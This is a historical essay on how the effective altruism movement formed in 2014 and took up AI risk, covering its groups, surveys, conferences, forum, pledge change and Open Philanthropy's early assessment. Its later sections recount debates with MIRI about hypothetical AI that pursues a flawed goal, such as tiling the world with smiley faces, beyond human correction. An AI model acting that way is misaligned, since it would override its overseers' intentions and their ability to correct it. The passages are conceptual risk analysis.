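# Effective altruism in 2014: how the movement came together and took up AI risk

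## Effective altruism and its view of AI risk before the summer of 2014

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then doing it. The name also covers the movement of donors, charities, academics and online communities who share this aim but disagree about a good deal. They use "cause" to mean a broad problem that someone can give money or a career to, such as global poverty, factory farming or AI risk. AI risk here means chiefly the risk that very capable artificial intelligence systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them. During 2014 the movement gained a large shared conference and a common forum, and its largest prospective funder started to investigate AI risk. Some members had already been worrying about it for years.

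The movement owes a lot to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and in particular to Peter Singer, a philosopher who argued in the early 1970s that affluent people should give away far more than they do. But members don't have to be utilitarians. In a 2016 speech, Ord and MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who started the movement's best-known pledge society, included people who also care about equality or rights, and MacAskill described effective altruism as the pursuit of a question, with no fixed list of causes. Members call this attitude cause-neutral, meaning that they try not to commit to a cause in advance and to choose the one where they think they can do the most good.

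### The groups that fed the movement

Toby Ord and William MacAskill met in an Oxford college graveyard in the spring of 2009. Ord had already decided to give away most of his lifetime income. Later that year they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do a lot of good.

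Both groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed a parent charity, and it needed a name. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014) lists 17 people who voted on the name in December 2011. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) over options including "Rational Altruist Community" and "Big Visions Network". MacAskill expected that the public would never hear of it. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman listed eight rival labels for the movement in *A Name for a Movement?*. In February 2013, he added a note that people seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

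GiveWell, a charity evaluator, developed separately. Two former investment analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded it in 2007, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*. In its early years it studied both schooling for poor children in New York and global poverty, and concluded that donations achieved much more abroad. According to GiveWell's *Current Research Priorities* (2014), a top charity had to serve the global poor, run programmes backed by rigorous and repeated studies, and accept thorough public scrutiny. Research on AI could hardly meet that standard of evidence, and GiveWell kept a separate project, GiveWell Labs, for giving that did not fit its usual criteria.

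The part of the movement focused on animals was younger and smaller. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, 80,000 Hours incubated Animal Charity Evaluators in 2012 to do for animal charities roughly what GiveWell did for poverty charities.

Another group was the rationalists, many of whom lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. They met on LessWrong, a community blog started in 2009 that taught people to reason more accurately and achieve their aims more effectively. Its leading writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked on AI risk. MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. A sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran training in reasoning.

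The Oxford camp, associated with poverty, and the California camp, associated with AI, overlapped. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group that Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that sponsored LessWrong, and he remembers being the one who told the rationalists about GiveWell. In the graveyard conversation, Ord also brought up existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of humanity falling permanently and drastically short of its potential. MacAskill recalled thinking this was "literally insane". The movement's name also has Californian precursors. Readers of MacAskill's account pointed out that Yudkowsky had used the phrase in 2007, and that someone had written a page on "EffectiveAltruism" for a futurist wiki in 2003.

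### Three tests for choosing a cause

A cause-neutral donor needs a way to compare bed nets with vegetarian leaflets and with research on computer systems that don't exist yet. GiveWell used three tests, which 80,000 Hours adopted and restated in ordinary words in *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013).

Importance is how much better the world becomes if people make progress on a problem. Tractability is how much extra effort would help. A perpetual motion machine would be wonderful, but no amount of effort will produce one. Crowdedness is how much others are already doing about the problem. Pushing aside a paramedic to resuscitate the patient yourself achieves nothing, however important resuscitation is. The value of extra help can also fall gradually. The first malaria nets go to the worst-hit places and later ones go to people at lower risk, so each additional net does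 less good.

These tests are hard to apply separately. In *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*, a post of 22 May 2014 about American politics, GiveWell's staff admitted that they could not judge importance without some idea of what a victory would look like, which depends on what is possible. Gaps in the existing work might also make a field more tractable than it appears. GiveWell thought it could sort causes by importance only into enormous, reasonable and relatively minor, and was not very confident even of that. So it looked for causes that clearly stood out on one test and did at least as well as their rivals on the other two. Robert Wiblin, replying under the post, asked GiveWell to consider also how sure a funder can be of pushing in the right direction. Karnofsky agreed that this mattered but would not call a cause outstanding on that basis.

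80,000 Hours then scored eleven causes in *Which cause is most effective?*. The page is undated, but it refers to GiveWell Labs, a name that GiveWell dropped in August 2014, so it was very probably written in the months before. Five of the eleven are enough to show how the causes compared. A score of 5 means very high relative to the other causes on the list, and a high score for uncrowdedness means that few others are working on the cause.

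| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is one bad enough to worsen the long-term course of humanity, up to and including extinction. AI falls in this category. 80,000 Hours wrote that it took seriously the "unusual view" that some of the largest such risks would come from new technologies, and its examples included synthetic biology and artificial general intelligence. It named MIRI and FHI among the organisations in the field. The category scored high on uncrowdedness partly because the top foundations spent about 0.1% of their money on these risks. It scored low on tractability because of ignorance about what would help and fear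 of doing harm. Someone studying the dangers of synthetic biology, for example, might discover a dangerous use of it.

80,000 Hours called all this informed guesswork and acknowledged that its list depended most on how much weight one gives to future generations. Someone who gives them less weight, it said, might start the list with promoting effective altruism, followed by factory farming and global health. Catastrophic risks would then drop out of the top five.

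### The "Astronomical Waste" argument

Many in the movement took their reason for giving future people so much weight from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a seven-page philosophy paper that predates all the organisations above except MIRI.

Bostrom starts by estimating how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or around 10²⁹ a second. The estimate is smaller without simulated minds. If each star supports only 10¹⁰ biological people, the total is 10²³, and the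 loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk far ahead of speeding up technology, even though the loss from each second of delay seems to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. Extinction forfeits the whole period. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In practice, then, the utilitarian rule "maximise expected utility" becomes "minimise existential risk".

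This argument understandably gripped people who were used to multiplying probabilities by payoffs. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, then even with the smaller figure of 10²³ people, the expected gain is a hundred billion lives for every century that the settlement lasts, far more than the same donation could save by buying bed nets. Others distrusted the argument, just as understandably, because nobody can check whether a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, leaves it unchanged, or raises it.

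The argument also needs the ethical premises that future lives are worth living, that a life does not count for less because many others exist, and that value does not shrink much merely because it lies far in the future. Bostrom also considers the view that only people who exist or will exist anyway matter, not merely possible people. On this view, if nobody now alive will see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person in the present population. That loss would be terrible but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease, so reducing the risk becomes "very important but not completely dominating". If some people now alive might survive to enjoy the settled future, they have an interest in reaching it quickly as well as safely.

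The paper gives a reason to care about existential risk in general, but it does not treat AI as a danger. A reader who applies it to AI has to add that AI is among the larger risks and that somebody can usefully work on it now. MIRI's supporters believed both. Others in the movement accepted the value of the far future but not these further claims, and Karnofsky had published doubts about MIRI in particular. Rice records both tendencies in 2013. In May Nick Beckstead, one of the voters on CEA's name, submitted a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. In July and August Peter Hurford published three LessWrong posts explaining scepticism about such causes. In one, Hurford asked how MIRI could know that it had a medium probability of success.

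### The 2014 survey

Hurford later led the analysis of a survey of the movement, which is the best evidence of what ordinary members thought. A team from two EA groups, .impact and Charity Science, announced the survey on 2 May 2014 and published the results in March 2015. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues counted 2,408 visitors to the survey page. Of these, 1,146 answered whether "effective altruist" described them, however loosely, and 813 said yes. The team asked these 813 people which causes they thought they should devote resources to, and let them tick as many as they liked.

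| Cause | Respondents | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity (building up the movement itself) | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Cause prioritisation | 345 | 42% |
| AI risks | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risk | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Other far-future concerns | 233 | 29% |

Somewhat more people chose AI risk than animals. The three options about AI, other existential risks and the far future overlapped heavily, and 441 people, or 54%, ticked at least one of them. The count for rationality is probably too high, because the option read "improving rationality or science" and people with no interest in CFAR ticked it too.

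Donations followed a partly similar pattern. For 2013, 211 respondents reported giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, 114 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and 101 to GiveDirectly, all recommended by GiveWell. MIRI came fourth with 77, ahead of GiveWell itself with 46. This ranking is by number of donors, not by amount given. Respondents gave $5.23 million in total, but the median gift was $450 and one donor gave $2 million.

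These 813 people were a convenience sample, since the team advertised the survey wherever it could and took whoever answered. LessWrong carried the survey, and it went to the mailing lists of MIRI and of CFAR's alumni. GiveWell and CEA did not distribute it, which Hurford and colleagues attributed to their own poor planning and to those groups' needs. At least 332 self-described effective altruists wanted to put resources into AI risk, a substantial number given Ben Todd's estimate that the entire movement had between one and two thousand people. They made up 41% of the sample, but that percentage cannot be generalised to the movement, and collecting more answers through the same channels would not have helped.

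Gregory Lewis, who had given the team feedback, pressed this point hard when the results came out. He compared the survey to one that reaches Oxford's Christians through their churches, where a Catholic priest is enthusiastic and an evangelical pastor declines to take part. Such a survey would find that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic. Lewis could believe that the team had over-sampled LessWrong readers by 5 or 10%, or by a factor of three, and thought that figures with so much unknown bias might leave people worse informed than their own impressions would. Another critic objected to the team calling poverty the "clear leader" and supporting this with a significance test. The largest of the movement's four main clusters was only about twice the size of the smallest, and nobody had reason to expect them to be exactly equal. Hurford conceded that the test was unnecessary.

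The team argued that a flawed survey was still better than anecdote, and that it had checked what it could. It wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's Facebook group. Of the 28 who replied, 39% supported work on existential risk, against 40% of those who had come from the group unprompted. The team admitted that 28 replies gave only weak reassurance. It also compared respondents by the link they had followed. Support for this work was 45.5% among those who came from LessWrong, 40% among those from Facebook and 33.9% among people the team had contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues marked this difference as highly significant in one place and said in another that it was not significant.

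Those three percentages allow a rough test of Lewis's worse case. Counting only a third of the LessWrong arrivals lowers support across the three groups only slightly, from 41.5% to 39.5%, so over-sampling LessWrong cannot explain the result by itself. The people the survey never reached are a bigger problem. Giving What We Can had 644 members in November 2014, yet only 72 respondents reported having given 10% of their income. Some members were students on a smaller pledge, but the gap still suggests that the survey missed many of the Oxford givers, who may well have cared less about AI.

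The team counted responses up to 5 October 2014, about three months after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, and did not break them down by date, so the figure of 332 may partly reflect opinion after the book. The donations to MIRI reflect earlier opinion, because people made them in 2013. So does a survey that 80,000 Hours ran among its own members and published in March 2014, in which existential risk came third among causes, behind global poverty and promoting effective altruism. GiveWell, looking in mid-2014 for people who thought broadly about global catastrophic risks, found that most of them already had ties to the effective altruist community. One group of effective altruists was already funding work on AI risk before 2014, so it is wrong to say that the movement's members first took it up that year, though this is closer to the truth about the movement's largest funder.

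## The summit, the forum and the pledge

At the start of 2014, a donor to MIRI and a donor to a malaria charity could both call themselves effective altruists without ever meeting. A conference in California, a discussion website and a reworded pledge made them more likely to meet.

### The Summit in Berkeley

Leverage Research, an organisation run by Geoff Anders that applied psychological theories to the work of altruists, held the first Effective Altruism Summit in the summer of 2013. According to *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, people from GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, MIRI, CFAR and an animal group attended or spoke, so the leading organisations had already met before 2014. For 2014, Leverage planned a bigger conference in Berkeley on the weekend of 2–3 August, as well as a smaller retreat in the style of the 2013 gathering.

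Ben Landau-Taylor announced both on LessWrong in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), writing that "more than ever, rationality and existential risk reduction are part of" the movement. The version on the movement's own blog lacks that sentence, presumably because its readers were also interested in other causes. People had to apply, and Landau-Taylor wrote that the organisers had to be selective because space was limited.

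A month before the conference, the organisers still had places to fill. In *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014), they said they particularly wanted newcomers. They expected 175 people, which would make it the movement's largest gathering so far, but the actual attendance is uncertain. A ticket cost $600, with discounts for anyone who could not afford it. One reader wondered whether $600 was a lot, given the other ways to spend it, and another replied that most business and non-profit summits cost more than $2,000.

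The date of the retreat is uncertain too. The LessWrong announcement put it before the conference, from 27 July to 1 August, but the blog version put it afterwards, from 4 to 9 August. The *Timeline of effective altruism* has the July dates but takes them from the LessWrong post, so it isn't independent evidence. MIRI's account, written afterwards, mentions the retreat first, which slightly favours the July dates.

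Peter Thiel's part in the 2014 event is also unclear. Thiel, a billionaire investor, had given money to both Leverage and MIRI for several years. He certainly spoke in 2013, when a participant's diary, The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, describes an evening talk in which he argued that the world gains more from inventing new technologies than from spreading existing ones. The timeline lists him as a speaker in 2014, citing the Summit's own website, and a much later forum comment calls him the sole keynote speaker. He was probably not the only one, because a commenter in *Open Thread 2*, writing soon after the event, mentioned a keynote by Robert Wiblin. Thiel was probably on the programme, but that is only weak evidence that he attended.

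MIRI's part is much better documented. According to MIRI (2014), its staff gave four talks across the retreat and the Summit, joined a panel and held office hours. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, gave an introduction to MIRI and a talk called "Steering the Future of AI". Yudkowsky spoke on "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations" and on what MIRI did and why. Judging by the titles, they argued that distant people matter morally, as well as for their own research. Staff from GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Giving What We Can were due to attend the same conference, so MIRI could make its case in person to people who had chosen to work on poverty.

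### Good Done Right

Academics held their own meeting, the Good Done Right conference, a few weeks earlier. Andreas Mogensen organised it at All Souls College, Oxford, from 7 to 9 July, and 80,000 Hours calls it the first academic conference on effective altruism. The registration notice listed speakers mainly from moral philosophy, including Derek Parfit, Thomas Pogge, Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom. It also listed Jeremy Lauer of the World Health Organization and Rachel Glennerster, who ran MIT's Poverty Action Lab, a centre for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

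The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed Bostrom's talk, "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy", as an invited keynote. Bostrom uses "crucial consideration" to mean an idea that would overturn someone's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, rather than only adjust them. One example is the point about extinction in the astronomical waste argument, which turns a utilitarian from speeding up technology to making it safe. A further consideration might reverse the advice again. Donors who expect such reversals have a reason to pay for research into priorities before they commit a lot of money to any one cause.

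Stafforini recalls in *Good Done Right* that some talks covered subjects that were later discussed more widely, such as moral trade. This is a bargain between people with different moral views who each think it makes the world better. For example, a meat-eater who cares most about poverty could give up meat in return for a vegetarian's donation to a malaria charity. The idea suits a movement whose members disagree about causes.

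The conference got people from different fields to argue with one another. In *Where economists can learn from philosophers and effective altruism*, Glennerster wrote that she found it refreshing to be challenged by the philosophers, even where she ended up disagreeing, and that they had convinced her economists should reconsider parts of their work.

### The Effective Altruism Forum

Between conferences, people in the movement talked on Facebook, LessWrong and scattered personal blogs. They also had the Effective Altruism Blog, which started in mid-2013 and published posts by invitation only. On 10 September 2014, Ryan Carey, a doctor from Melbourne who was studying bioinformatics in London, replaced that blog with a public forum, which belonged to no organisation at its launch. Mihai Badic designed the site, and a company called Trike Apps built it from LessWrong's code.

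Carey explained how the forum worked in *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*. Anyone could sign up and comment straight away. Comments branched into separate threads, so several arguments could run under one post, which Facebook handled badly. Readers voted on contributions, and the votes added up to a score called karma. The site hid comments with poor scores. Robby Bensinger, a user, had warned that people tend to vote for whatever they agree with, so Carey labelled the buttons "I found this helpful" and "I didn't find this helpful". Writing a post required 30 karma at first, but Carey lowered this to ten after the first month.

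A user explained in *Open Thread* that Carey kept the content general and carefully chosen for that first month so that newcomers of all kinds would feel at home. The forum opened with about 100 posts from the old blog and gained 43 new ones in the month, and Carey did not have to delete any comments.

Carey also compared the 36 new posts in the forum's first three weeks to the old blog's average of 0.1 posts a week. The 0.1 figure can't be right if the blog supplied the hundred or so archived articles, as Carey said in the same piece, because at that rate it would have published only six or seven posts in its 15 months. A hundred posts in that time would be about one and a half a week, compared with 12 a week on the new forum. That is still a large increase, though Carey had spent the weeks before the launch asking people to write for the forum.

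The forum's code and many of its first users came from LessWrong, so those users asked how closely the new site would resemble the old one. In *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, posted on LessWrong, Carey expected people to propose projects, offer resources and discuss how to choose effective actions. Carey thought few of them would want to discuss the technical side of artificial intelligence or decision theory, and that those who did would use LessWrong.

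Some readers worried anyway. One hoped for a balanced set of topics, and did not want to see 10% of conversations about reducing the risk from advanced AI and only 1% about government policy. Another joked that the proper balance was 99% AI and 0.001% policy. A third argued that the forum would waste most of its potential if four-fifths of its users came from LessWrong, because LessWrong readers already thought about altruism and usually put less time and money into it than full-time charity workers did. This reader had friends who might join, but feared that the mathematics filling the front page would scare them off.

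Carey's prediction held up fairly well on the early forum. Carey named "Effective altruism as the most exciting cause in the world", "Supportive scepticism" and "Cosmopolitanism" as the top pieces, none of which sounds like a post about AI. The people who introduced themselves at the end of the first month included a mining statistician from Perth who gave to GiveWell's charities, a board member of an animal rights group in Wisconsin, and a student in Canberra who wanted to research AI safety. But AI had been discussed from early on. In August, on the old blog, Owen Cotton-Barratt had written about what different speeds of AI progress would mean for strategy, and Nick Beckstead had posted a conversation with Karnofsky and Yudkowsky about the long-run future. Carey had expected the technical work to stay on LessWrong, and the new site already covered questions of strategy and priorities.

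People also used the forum to complain. In *Open Thread 2*, a nanny who had until recently earned less than $30,000 a year wrote that it was off-putting when people assumed every reader was a high earner in their twenties. In the same thread, people argued over whether living in a van to save money for charity would make the movement look too strange. The commenter who mentioned Wiblin's keynote said it had addressed the opposite danger, that people would apply the label to anyone who gave $10 to Oxfam. This commenter thought the movement's working standard was to give 10% of lifetime income to the most effective charity one can find. Giving What We Can already asked roughly the same of its members, though its pledge specified the developing world.

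### Giving What We Can changes its pledge

Giving What We Can had its best year so far. Giving What We Can (2014) reported these changes:

| | End of 2013 | End of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 391 | Over 800 |
| Amount pledged | $147 million | $344 million |
| Local chapters | 15 | 26 |

The amount pledged is a forecast of what members will give if they keep their promise until they retire. By the end of 2014 they had given a little over $5 million. Membership is a more reliable measure, and much of its growth came late in the year. The society had 644 members in November, after gaining about 250 in the first ten months or so, and it added more than 150 in the last few weeks of the year.

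At the start of December the society changed its pledge, and later that month some students campaigned for people to take it as a New Year's resolution.

The old pledge committed members to give their 10% to the organisations that could do the most with it "to help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". The new one replaced the first part of this phrase with "to improve the lives of others" and kept the rest. It also dropped a reference to the developing world from the opening sentence. Existing members could choose whether to switch.

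The staff gave several reasons for the change when they consulted people about it. Singer and MacAskill both had books on effective altruism due out in 2015, and the staff feared that a surge of new interest would dilute the term unless it came with a definite commitment. They also disliked that having separate organisations for separate causes seemed to ask people to choose one cause permanently. Under the old pledge, a member who became convinced that factory farming was the most urgent problem would have to leave the society, even while giving just as much. The staff considered adding a second pledge alongside the first, but they had tried that before, with a promise to give more after a future pay rise, and it had mostly caused confusion.

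The rewording did little for people worried about AI. The old pledge already covered people "in the years to come", and a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill people in developing countries too. Some of the society's members gave for this reason, and the staff said the change was unlikely to affect them. The word "people" did not cover animals, so the change mattered mainly to donors who put animals first.

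One commenter on the forum strongly opposed broadening the pledge beyond poverty. The commenter argued that almost all morally serious people agree that it is good to give a lot of money to the very poor, while animal welfare and existential risk have far less support. In the commenter's view, the pledge therefore attracted people who would never have joined a movement with the full set of effective altruist beliefs, and their presence helped stop the movement from becoming insular and overconfident. The commenter noted that the society's whole website was about poverty and never mentioned animal suffering, and feared that poverty would become a façade kept up by insiders who had privately decided that something else mattered more. The commenter suggested setting up a separate cause-neutral pledge instead. Tom Ash was already building a registry where people could declare their donations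 to any cause, and it opened in October.

The staff replied that the society would go on researching and promoting only poverty charities. In a plan published in May, Giving What We Can (2014) had described its goal as a world without extreme poverty, and the staff intended to keep that goal. They did not think that admitting other causes might also be very effective weakened the case for fighting poverty. They noted that some members already gave to FHI and that this had not interfered with the society's work. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith. It is less convincing about the façade, because a promise from the current staff could not settle a worry about what would happen over many years as the membership changed.

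The figures for new members offer some early evidence. Ravi Patel, a medical student in Cambridge, ran the New Year's campaign with friends through a Facebook event. Jonathan Courtney, the society's new director of community, later counted 83 people who had clicked "attend" or "maybe" and then joined in December or January. Seven of them said they meant to give to causes other than fighting poverty, as did about seven others who joined in the same period without clicking on the event.

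Even if all 14 joined only because of the new wording, the campaign still brought in 76 people who planned to give to poverty charities and could have taken the old pledge. The campaign therefore explains more of the surge than the rewording does, and Courtney, who had talked to many of the new members, agreed. The society wrote in its annual review that Patel and a fellow member organised the event "in light of" the change. Courtney wrote that the event and the change merely coincided and that the staff had not heard from Patel beforehand. Courtney's account is more specific and probably right.

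The count leaves out anyone who heard about the campaign from a friend and never clicked on the event, and the society would have gained perhaps 25 members a month without any campaign. Some people who intended to give to poverty charities may also have liked a pledge that left them free to change their mind. But two months in, there was no sign that people focused on other causes were taking over the membership.

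### New projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism

CEA, the parent charity of Giving What We Can, spent the year starting projects that weren't tied to a single cause. One was the Global Priorities Project, run jointly with FHI, which compared the world's most pressing problems, as Niel Bowerman explained in *Special Projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2014). For most of 2014 the project had only one dedicated researcher, who worked three-quarters time. It wrote mainly for academics and people in government, and prepared a report with FHI and the Oxford Martin School on unprecedented risks from technology.

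Bowerman and MacAskill led the other new project, Effective Altruism Outreach, which was meant to publicise the movement and stop it from collapsing or stagnating. In *Effective altruism outreach plans*, published in May, Bowerman observed that nobody was managing the movement's public image, and listed ways it could go wrong. It might become too mainstream, so that giving 1% to Oxfam counted as effective altruism, or too weird, for example through a "sole focus on existential risks from artificial intelligence".

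By December the same project was advising FHI on how to make press coverage of AI more accurate. This didn't contradict Bowerman's position, since Bowerman had objected to AI as the movement's only concern, and FHI wanted help with a subject that the press was already covering. In 2014, CEA's staff helped the people who worked on AI but kept the subject away from the front of the movement's publicity. The outreach team's best-known success that year was unrelated to AI. MacAskill criticised the Ice Bucket Challenge, a viral fundraiser for research into motor neurone disease, and CEA credited the resulting articles with about £10,000 in donations to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worms. CEA got that figure from the charity, which had seen a spike in donations and asked some of the donors what had prompted them.

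In *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, Bowerman (2014) asked for £139,000 for the following year. The plans included a fund for new projects, publicity for the two books, and a successor to the Summit. CEA would take the event over from Leverage and turn it into Effective Altruism Global, with conferences on three continents.

Peter Hurford asked whether all this made CEA a single point of failure for the movement. Bowerman agreed that this was a real danger and said CEA was changing its governance so that projects could leave more easily. A colleague was less worried, because CEA employed a smaller share of the people working on effective altruism than ever, and GiveWell was growing faster.

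## How GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project and assessed AI risk

CEA could bring the movement's members together but had little money to give away. GiveWell Labs was likely to have far more. GiveWell had started the project in 2011 for less conventional giving. Its partner in the project was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In August 2014 the partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project.

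In March, GiveWell (2014) set a goal of committing by the end of the year to one to three causes in each of two fields, American policy and global catastrophic risks, but admitted it might well miss it. Each commitment would probably mean several years of work by at least one staff member and $5–30 million a year. Even $5 million was a large sum for AI risk, since MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

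### Karnofsky's objections to MIRI

Holden Karnofsky had been arguing with MIRI about AI for some time. Its supporters kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it, and Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. He understood MIRI to be arguing that somebody might soon build a machine far more intelligent than people, that the machine would reshape the world to maximise whatever goal it had, and that nobody could stop it. On this argument, researchers had to work out in advance how to give such a machine a goal people could live with. MIRI called this work "Friendliness" theory.

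Karnofsky thought this plan would probably fail even if MIRI carried it out well. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if its researchers switched on their machine, even with a proof of its safety that 100 brilliant people had checked. The proof might define safety wrongly, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world, and the researchers would have had no chance to learn from experiments.

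Karnofsky preferred AI that worked as what he called a tool rather than an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky observed that nearly all existing software worked like Google Maps, and argued that a very intelligent program could too. He thought such a program might even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that MIRI had barely discussed this possibility.

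Some people told Karnofsky that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would not bother to apply Friendliness theory, so it would be better to work on security measures against such people. His answer is a reasonable criticism of MIRI's research, but it implies that tools keep the world safe only if nobody turns them into agents.

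He also doubted that theory written so early would be useful. He thought specialised programs might transform the world long before a general intelligence arrived, and he compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by MIRI as an organisation. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He thought an organisation making such momentous claims should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement in which either agreed with MIRI's specific views, and Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general.

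MIRI's supporters often replied that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment named by Yudkowsky in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but if you decide by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, the stranger can always name a reward big enough to make you hand over the wallet. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, and Karnofsky acknowledged that MIRI's leading figures also rejected the supporters' argument.

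Karnofsky still considered reducing extinction risks fairly promising and planned to investigate it. In the meantime, he suggested that donors who cared about the cause put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that MIRI had not answered clearly in writing.

### The argument about smiley faces

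On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, together with two scientists who shared many of his doubts about MIRI's strategy. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. All five approved a summary of their disagreements, which MIRI released with the conversation in January 2014.

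Yudkowsky described a hypothetical AI that maximises the number of smiling faces. While it is weak, it can only get people to smile by making them happy, so its programmers are pleased. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with tiny smiley faces instead.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei said that the AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile at all. It seemed weird to him that anyone would give such a sophisticated system a goal so "brittle". Yudkowsky replied that the programmers would not know what goal they had given it. They would have seen it make people happy 10,000 times and assumed that was its goal. The AI, he said, would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well.

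Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would break down long before it became dangerous. Amodei likewise suspected that many potentially world-ending AIs would first fail because of their own mistaken beliefs. Yudkowsky thought this was true of beliefs but not of goals. In his view, an AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and then either corrects them or fails. Nothing corrects a bad goal in the same way, because a machine with the goal of making paperclips can learn everything there is to know about people and still keep that goal.

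Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, because his critics kept treating a problem with an AI's goals as a problem with its understanding. By 2015 Open Philanthropy, with Amodei and Steinhardt as its scientific advisers, was describing the risk much as he had. It wrote that the danger was an AI that intensely pursued the flawed goal it had been given, rather than one that misunderstood people's wishes.

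Yudkowsky had a weaker answer to Steinhardt's point about incentives. Steinhardt accepted that giving an AI the right goals was a real problem, but expected people to work on it for commercial reasons, since they would want machines to do things that nobody could specify by hand. Researchers already had programs that inferred what an expert driver cared about from how they drove, though Yudkowsky noted that people had labelled the types of road beforehand. He doubted that commercial research would get as far as teaching AI human values before AI suddenly became much more capable, but this was a forecast that Steinhardt had no reason to share.

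Karnofsky interrupted to say that the others seemed to assume people would one day write down a goal, hand it to an AI and press "go". He expected many opportunities for testing first, and thought that future researchers with better AI tools would be much better able to solve these problems. Yudkowsky feared that dangerous AI would arrive too soon after such tools.

They made some progress on tools and agents. Yudkowsky said that a system without goals might be possible but would take 50 years longer to build than a safe agent, because he expected AI systems to help design their successors and did not see how one without goals could do that. Steinhardt answered that programmers already used software to help them write programs. Amodei said he had not realised that Yudkowsky's objection was mainly about difficulty. The argument was now about which kind of system people would build first, and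 none of them had a way to settle that in 2013.

They also disagreed about who could do the research, which mattered to a funder deciding whether to support MIRI or universities. Karnofsky believed that the main thing academics lacked was cause neutrality, and that they would do good work on AI safety if somebody got them interested. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description of the problem would be enough for academics to start. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before it could hand it over to them.

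### Whether existential risk was neglected

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 16 January 2014 to discuss existential risk more generally. They did not know his views on it. Yudkowsky had been searching for them under "existential risk", but GiveWell used the term "global catastrophic risks". In an edited email exchange from around the same time (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped" about the far future. He denied that this was for public relations and said he had found his views hard to convey.

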